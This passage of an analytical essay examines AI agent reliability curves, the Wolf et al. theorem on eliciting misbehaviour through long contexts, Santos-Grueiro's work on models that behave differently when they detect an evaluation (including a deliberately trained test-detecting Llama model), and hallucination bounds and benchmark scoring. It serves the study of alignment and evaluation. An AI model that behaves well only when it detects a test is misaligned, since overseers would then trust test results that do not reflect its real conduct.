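| 0.6 | 0.15T | 0.0009T | 3 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.05T | 0.00001T | 0.04 seconds | 31% |

For a given half-life, a lower κ means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. Larger language models had lower hazard rates, but Hamilton found no relation between their size and κ. He suggested that people are better than models at correcting their own errors, so they rarely fail after the first few minutes.

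The human value of κ is hard to take literally. Combined with a 50% point of an hour and a half, it implies that skilled professionals fail 12% of one-minute tasks. In METR (2026), a main contributor to METR's paper says that people often failed the timed tasks for irrelevant reasons. If that happens at every task length, it flattens the curve and lowers κ regardless of how well people correct their errors.

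### Ord's revision

Twelve days after Hamilton's essay, Ord conceded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because the Weibull shape parameter κ was significantly below 1 for every language model, which indicates a declining hazard rate. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so always fits at least as well.

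Ord also predicted that Claude Opus 4.5 would have a κ close to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. Its κ turned out to be similar to that of other agents, which he found puzzling.

Later data strengthen the case against the half-life curve. In Barry's research note for METR (2026), the standard logistic fit puts Claude Opus 4.6's 80% point at about 0.1 times its 50% point, whereas Ord's curve requires 0.32 times. Errors in the human times explain part of the gap, since they flatten the fitted curve. But after Barry corrected for them, four curves still gave ratios between 0.17 and 0.20.

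METR's and Hamilton's curves could not have failed this test, because each can match any ratio. Ord's curve made a prediction specific enough to be wrong, and he had offered it partly as a baseline for measuring deviations. It also gave κ a natural reference point. Discussion of METR's data had mostly been about where the 50% point lay, but after Ord's essay researchers began to ask whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works.

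### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Hamilton's result does not answer that question. Each of METR's tasks has only one length, so the curve compares different tasks and does not follow an agent through any of them. Suppose that half the tasks of each length are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The hazard rate is constant within every task. The agent completes 45% of one-hour tasks. If a single constant rate applied to all tasks, it would complete 4% of four-hour tasks, but it completes 25%. Nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easy half, so the overall curve looks like that of an agent whose hazard rate falls during a task.

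This is the effect that turns exponentials into power laws when researchers average over repeated attempts. It can even produce METR's logistic curve exactly. If hazard rates r vary between tasks with density h·e^(−hr), the average success rate is

∫ e^(−rt) · h·e^(−hr) dr = 1/(1 + t/h)

which is METR's formula with a slope β of 1 and a 50% horizon of h.

Ord warned of this possibility in a 2025 footnote but does not return to it in his revision. The possibility weakens the argument that persuaded him, because the language models all attempted the same tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks would have pushed every κ below 1 at once.

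*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve is weak evidence of how the hazard rate changes within each task. Let k describe that change, as κ does for the whole curve. If the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, any k equal to or greater than κ can produce a curve with that κ. A κ of 0.7 is therefore compatible with a rate that falls gently within each task, stays constant or rises. In one simulation where the rate was constant within each task but difficulty varied between tasks, the fitted κ was 0.53.

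Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If a task's difficulty is Z, one attempt succeeds with probability e^(−Z·t^k), and two attempts both succeed with probability

e^(−2Z·t^k) = e^(−Z·(2^(1/k)·t)^k)

The chance of two successes at length t therefore equals the chance of one success at length 2^(1/k)·t. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding at two one-hour tasks should be as likely as succeeding at one two-hour task. In the example above, both happen 36% of the time.

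Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no sign that the failure rate falls within tasks. In METR's original release, all five leading language models had an estimated rate that rises within tasks, with 95% intervals that excluded a constant rate. The same was true of nine of the ten models in the enlarged suite, but of none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, so the evidence for a rising rate is fragile.

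### The same steps in a longer task

The test also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked the corresponding assumption on a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the first 48 by 32 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

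An agent can therefore do worse on long tasks because every step is harder from the start, not because its failure rate rises during the task. Zhao proved that when longer tasks have lower success rates, results recorded only at the end can't distinguish between these explanations. Benchmarks would have to record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints. Zhao did this in an experiment and found that failures also became more frequent within runs. Qwen3-8B completed all 48 steps about 50 percentage points less often than a constant failure rate based on its first 24 steps would predict.

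Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the chain mechanism by counting steps instead of human minutes. Across nine mostly older language models and four synthetic tasks, success fell geometrically, as q^N implies, in 28 of 36 combinations, though the only alternatives considered were a straight line and a sudden threshold. The results for individual agents fit this pattern less well. In a task where the agent had to inspect each link of a hidden chain to find the next, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links. A constant failure rate would then imply 76% success with 16 links, but the model succeeded 13% of the time.

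Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard rate. But a hazard rate is measured only over runs that have not yet failed. Agents rarely recovered after a mistake, so the drop may partly reflect earlier errors carried forward.

Human time can also be a poor measure of the number of steps. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten language models 396 tasks in four ranges of human time, and concluded that success falls faster than a constant failure rate predicts. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 76% of tasks of up to five minutes and 22% of those lasting 30 minutes to two hours. They compared the 22% with 0.758⁴, or 33%, which treats the longer tasks as four times as long. In human minutes the longer tasks are at least six times as long, so a constant rate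 per human minute predicts at most 0.758⁶, or 19%. For tasks of two hours or more, it predicts at most 0.1%, but Qwen3 30B completed 34%.

Their results suggest that the failure rate per human minute falls. One reason is that document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Nguyen and Fithian similarly found that in METR's suite, difficulty for language models barely rises from tasks that take people 2 minutes to those that take 30. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of half-hour ones.

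### The 99% point

The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates that companies often need. If an agent's 50% horizon is 40 hours, roughly the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra, its 99% horizon is 35 minutes under the half-life model and less than six minutes under a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.7. Ord notes that Hamilton's Weibull fits give a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he considers the true 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

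The existing data can't show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is the better model. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and the logistic curve for seven others. In Barry's held-out tests, the two curves predicted about equally well. The curves nearly coincide between success rates of 20% and 80% and separate only where failures or successes are rare.

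The METR author estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, whereas METR's whole suite had about 230. With 300 tasks, a 99% reliable agent would fail three on average, but a 98% reliable agent would still have about a 15% chance of failing three or fewer. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes, because if even 2% were impossible, every agent's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

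## Theorems about alignment and hallucination

Anyone with METR's data can estimate the only coefficient in Ord's half-life curve, so the data could contradict the curve. Theorems about language models also contain coefficients. One is a share that researchers can count in the training text, but another is the weight of a hidden component that nobody can extract. An experiment can only test whether a theorem's conditions hold for a particular language model, and to do that, researchers must be able to measure the terms in those conditions.

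### A component with weight α

Alignment training brings a language model's behaviour closer to what its developers want, mostly by making bad responses rarer. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that under certain conditions rarity gives little protection, because some preceding text will bring the bad behaviour back. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They write the probability that a language model gives to any series of sentences as a mixture:

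P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has read anything. The theorem requires α to be above zero. It also requires the average score of P₋ to stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. Finally, in text drawn from P₋, the logarithm of each new sentence's probability must on average be higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β. The theorem then guarantees that for any ε > 0 there is a context of

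(1/β)·(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the next sentence has an average score below γ + ε.

The proof uses Bayes' rule to reweight the two components in proportion to the probability each assigns to the text so far. If every sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by e^β, the odds after n sentences are at least α·e^(βn), which equals 4/ε at the length in the theorem. P₊ then has a weight of at most ε/4, too little to raise the average score by ε.

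With invented values of α = one in a million, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the length is 17.5 sentences. Cutting α to one in a trillion raises it only to 31, but leaving α at one in a million and cutting β to 0.1 raises it to 175.

This length is sufficient but not necessary. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting context length could serve as a guardrail, since a better-aligned model needs a longer context. That would follow only if this length were the minimum, and their appendix notes that shorter contexts may work.

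The conditions are also stricter than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, within the limits of the framework. But suppose a language model produces an insult in one sentence out of a million, regardless of what it has read. The insult has a finite probability, yet the theorem doesn't apply, because the model contains no component that keeps insulting people, and α is therefore zero.

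### Choosing α and β after the test

If testers try contexts of up to 100 sentences and never see the behaviour, a defender of the theorem's relevance can answer that, with ε = 0.1, α is one in a million and β is below 0.175, or that β is 1 and α is below about 10⁻⁴². The defender can also say that the testers missed the right context, because the theorem guarantees only that one exists. Any failure to find the behaviour is therefore compatible with some values of α and β.

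Independent measurements could rule out these replies, but α doesn't have a single value to measure. If 1% of a language model's sentences are insults, P₋ could be a component that always insults, with α = 0.01, or one that insults 80% of the time, with α = 0.0125. The sentences give no reason to prefer either division.

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the true components, so they used stand-ins. They used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, fine-tuned to show the undesirable side of a behaviour, for P₋ and the unmodified chat model for P₊. For agreeableness, this gave a β of about 20. Across their experiments, they estimated β at between 5 and 20 and ln(1/α) at between 18 and 30, so α would be between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion.

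They also measured the distance between the chat model's distribution and that of the stand-in for P₋ as the context grew. A line through the values for the first three sentences implied a length, ln(1/α)/β, of about three sentences, and the chat model's behaviour changed at a similar length. This agreement was partly guaranteed, because two models with nearly identical distributions must have nearly identical average scores. The informative result is that the two distributions converged, since they might not have.

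However, the stand-ins don't quite fit the theorem. The same chat model served as P₊ in the estimate of β and as the whole mixture P in the experiment on convergence. Under the theorem, the distance from P₋ must stay above β for P₊ but shrink towards zero for P.

Comparisons between language models may be more useful than the absolute values. Wolf and colleagues used the same method and found that β was about five times smaller for a model without alignment training. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, which would lower α and raise β. Researchers could test this on other pairs of models without finding the true components.

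### Two models that pass the same test

Wolf's theorem concerns behaviour that the right context would reveal. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers behaviour that a safety test never reveals. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Testers see the language model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on clues that a test is under way.
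- Two of the possible models behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

It concludes that no such test can tell those two models apart.

The proof takes one step. If two models give the same probability to every response in the test, they produce the same distribution of test results. The third assumption is that the models behave identically in the test, which is almost the whole conclusion. The proof never uses the assumption about clues. By the same argument, a thousand correct sums can't distinguish a working calculator from one that fails only on untested sums.

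The third assumption holds whenever the set of possible models is rich enough, which is always the case without further restrictions. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem a conditional limitation rather than a universal impossibility result.

The theorem implies that if a model that behaves well consistently and one that misbehaves only outside tests are both certain to pass a test, a pass doesn't change the odds between them. A tester who thought beforehand that the second was a hundred times less likely than the first should still think so afterwards. The theorem doesn't determine those prior odds, which are what people disagree about.

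Santos-Grueiro also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 1,500 examples, to output one label when its system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced normal use. With those exact system prompts, the model chose the right label for every new question. With 2,880 reworded versions, it was right only 15.9% of the time, and it gave the normal-use label correctly only once in 1,440 attempts. It had learned to react to particular wording, so a tester who rephrased the announcement would have noticed odd behaviour.

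The paper presents this model as an answer to the objection that training favours simple, consistent behaviour. The experiment shows that such models exist and are easy to make, but because the training examples explicitly taught the switch, it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

A less prominent result in the same paper has more predictive content. Let R record whether the language model is in a test or in real use, with equal probability, and let Z be everything it can observe. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. The probability of any response can then differ between tests and real use by at most

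√(2·I(Z; R))

If the mutual information is 0.005 nats, the difference is at most ten percentage points. Above 0.5 nats, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and so rules out nothing. This is the case for a test that the model can always recognise, which gives 0.69 nats.

By the same reasoning, if the best possible detector could tell tests from real use with 55% accuracy, no response could be more than ten percentage points more common in one than in the other. Researchers can build detectors and measure their accuracy, but if one performs poorly, a better one might still exist. Even a difference of one percentage point can matter at scale, since it amounts to ten million responses in a billion queries.

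Santos-Grueiro recommends examining a language model's internal activations as well as its responses. This could distinguish models that respond alike but compute differently. The theorem's argument still applies, though, because we can always imagine two models that also agree on every recorded activation.

### Facts that appear once

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often hallucinations occur, and researchers can find the bound's main term by counting. The bound covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts, but not sums, which follow rules.

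The bound also concerns calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A language model is calibrated in the sense of this theorem if statements that it generates with a certain probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n

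Here n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact, and MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. F/H is the ratio of true statements to false ones among all plausible statements of that kind.

MF is a share of mentions, not of facts. If a training text gives 500 people's birthdays once each and another 500 people's nine times each, MF is 500 out of 5,000 mentions, or 10%, although half the birthdays appear only once.

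The share of mentions in the training text that are the only mention of a fact estimates how often new text will mention a fact that the training text lacks. If any one mention were removed, the remaining text would lack that fact only if it had appeared once, so this share approximates the chance that the next mention will be of a new fact. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

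In this example, about 10% of future mentions will concern facts that were not in the language model's training data. A calibrated model must assign about 10% of its probability to statements that were not in that data. The training data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

Suppose MF is 20%, the training set has a million documents, and there are a billion false statements for every true one. A calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time. For a model with a miscalibration of 0.15, the minimum is 4.3%.

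The original bound rules out nothing for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the minimum is below zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a version that works for cases like this and allows for questions and "I don't know" answers. They also proved that some calibrated method does about as well as the bound permits. The table applies their formulas to birthdays when 20% of training examples are the only mention of someone's birthday.

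| Training examples | Minimum error rate if calibrated | Error rate that some calibrated method can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no minimum | 33% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The bound is a minimum error rate, so higher rates can't contradict it. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to published articles usually appear many times in training text, which makes the minimum low for those references. Language models still became notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as limited capacity.

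The bound is only a minimum. A language model that gives every plausible statement the same probability counts as calibrated, and nearly everything it generates is false. Some later papers nevertheless treat the bound as an estimate of the hallucination rate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that simple statistics of the training text can estimate the rate for a sufficiently calibrated model. *Innovation* (2026) says that a calibrated model's rate roughly equals the share of missing facts.

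*Innovation* identifies a more serious limit. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements have the same expected probability. Without that assumption, the error term grows with the amount of training text, and beyond a certain size the bound becomes vacuous.

### Measuring calibration

Miscalibration could play the same role as α and β. If a language model hallucinated less than its share of single mentions implies, a defender of the theorem could always say that the model must be badly calibrated. Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring miscalibration may be intractable for ordinary text, because people can phrase the same fact in many ways.

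The version by Kalai and colleagues makes this reply easier to check because it requires calibration at only one threshold, a probability of one divided by the number of possible errors. An auditor samples training text and generated text, then compares the share of each sample to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. If the shares are 70% and 65%, the miscalibration term is 0.05.

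Ordinary training should also keep this term small. Kalai and colleagues show that it equals the slope of the training loss as all the probabilities above the threshold are rescaled. If the slope is not zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so a well-trained model should have little miscalibration of this kind. Later stages of training have a different objective, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore applies most directly to base models, which have only been trained to predict text.

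### Experiments that vary the share

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlled how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. T5 and GPT-2 models fine-tuned on invented biographies also hallucinated less when a smaller share of the facts appeared only once.

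The results went in the expected direction, but the experiments didn't test the inequality strictly. When Miao and Kearns treated the bound as an equality, they found that the coefficients varied a lot between types of model and data, so they used the bound only as a guide. But testing a lower bound doesn't require fitted coefficients. With a share of 100%, 50% hallucination and 10,000 statements, miscalibration must have been at least 0.43 if the theorem's assumptions held and false statements vastly outnumbered true ones. Miao and Kearns knew the true distribution and measured miscalibration, so they could have checked the bound at every point. A violation would have shown that the film data broke one of the assumptions.

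They also deliberately raised miscalibration. In a data set where 27.65% of the facts appeared once, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. The hallucination rate of a small T5 model fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. But the same treatment made GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and they benefited only when the repetition came early in training.

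The bound is compatible with both results, because it makes miscalibration necessary but not sufficient for a low hallucination rate. The repetition also changed the training data. If the copies are counted, facts that appeared once made up about 18% of the examples in that last stage, instead of 28%. The theorem assumes independent samples, so it doesn't apply directly to the copied data, but part of the improvement may come from training on some facts more often.

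### A truth chosen to defeat the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a more sweeping conclusion with a theorem that contains nothing to measure. They define the truth as a function that gives one correct answer to every possible question, and say that a language model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, it gets at least one answer wrong. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. This invented example has three models and three questions:

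| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **7** | 4 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 7 | **5** | 2 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 5 | **9** |
| Truth | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Each true answer in the last row is one more than the bold number above it, so every model is wrong at least once. The same construction works for any infinite list of models that a computer program can generate, including every stage of their training. A variant makes every model wrong infinitely often.

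The proof starts with the language models and then constructs a set of correct answers that each of them gets wrong somewhere, so it doesn't show that every language model must get some real birthdays or chemical formulas wrong. The same argument applies to any other computer program that answers questions, such as a search engine.

A language model can also be wrong infinitely often and still be right almost always. If it errs only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it makes nine mistakes in the first billion. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger form of the theorem, in which a single truth makes every language model err infinitely often, but argues that the errors can be negligibly rare.

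Xu and colleagues also make some more specific claims. For example, a model whose computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the question can't list all strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, because there are 2ⁿ of them, which is more than a million at n = 20. Here they specify a task and a reason for failure, but few people would call an unfinished list a hallucination.

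Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a simple counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers can answer the questions these cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. By Xu's definition, it still hallucinates whenever the correct answer is something other than "I don't know". Both theorems are valid, and the disagreement is about whether declining to answer counts as an error. Most users would say it doesn't. Xu and colleagues themselves accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to models with access to outside knowledge.

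### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Language models still hallucinate when they could decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks score answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

Suppose one language model can answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest. Another can answer 55 correctly, guesses on the other 45 and gets 9 of them right. The second model scores 64 and ranks higher, despite giving 36 false answers.

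Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while WildBench could give partial credit. They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.5, an error loses one point, so the cautious model still scores 60 points and the guesser's score drops to 28. With t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of three points, although the paper lists it as two.

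Kalai and colleagues' proof about guessing is correct but, as they say, nearly trivial. Their substantive claim is that hallucinations remain common because developers train language models to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a second possible cause: human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. If that effect is large, changing the benchmarks would reduce hallucinations less than Kalai and colleagues expect.

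Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later published the claim about benchmarks in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). According to *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the paper's code, the team gave four frontier models 4,326 short factual questions under different instructions about when to abstain. This experiment can show whether models follow the instructions. To test the causal claim, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the usual scoring and one with penalties for errors, and compare how often they hallucinate.

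### The use of theorems without numbers

A theorem that predicts no measurement can still be useful if it shows that a guarantee people want is impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop. The result doesn't predict how often any real program will hang, but engineers know from it to settle for tools that handle most programs. Such a theorem also lists the conditions under which the guarantee is impossible, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to break at least one of them.

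| Hoped-for guarantee | Theorem against it | Ways to break its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Making bad behaviour very rare puts it out of reach | Wolf and colleagues | Remove the bad component entirely, or control the model's internal states while it runs |
| Passing a finite test proves good behaviour everywhere | Santos-Grueiro | Find independent reasons to exclude models that behave differently outside the test |
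| Better text prediction ends hallucinations about arbitrary facts | Kalai and Vempala | Give up calibration, or repeat rare facts in training |
| One language model answers every computable question correctly | Xu and colleagues | Restrict the questions, or supply outside knowledge |

This defence is strongest when people might otherwise have believed in the guarantee. Few testers think a finite test settles how a language model will behave everywhere, though Santos-Grueiro argues that the field commonly treats good test results as evidence of alignment in general. Wolf's theorem corrects the more tempting mistake of expecting a bad behaviour to become a thousand times harder to bring out when a developer makes it a thousand times rarer. Under the theorem's conditions, the context sufficient to bring it out grows by only ln(1,000)/β sentences, which is about seven if β is 1.

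That lesson depends on the theorem's conditions. Levins's example from ecology showed that a modest change of assumption can reverse a theorem's conclusion, and something similar can happen here. Suppose that the advantage of P₋ over P₊ falls from 1 for the first sentence to 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, instead of staying at 1. With α at one in a million and ε at 0.1, the same proof then guarantees the bad behaviour only after about 22 million sentences, rather than after 17.5 sentences. Wolf and colleagues note in their appendix that a declining β changes how the length depends on α. We can't tell from their stand-ins whether β declines for the true components of a language model.
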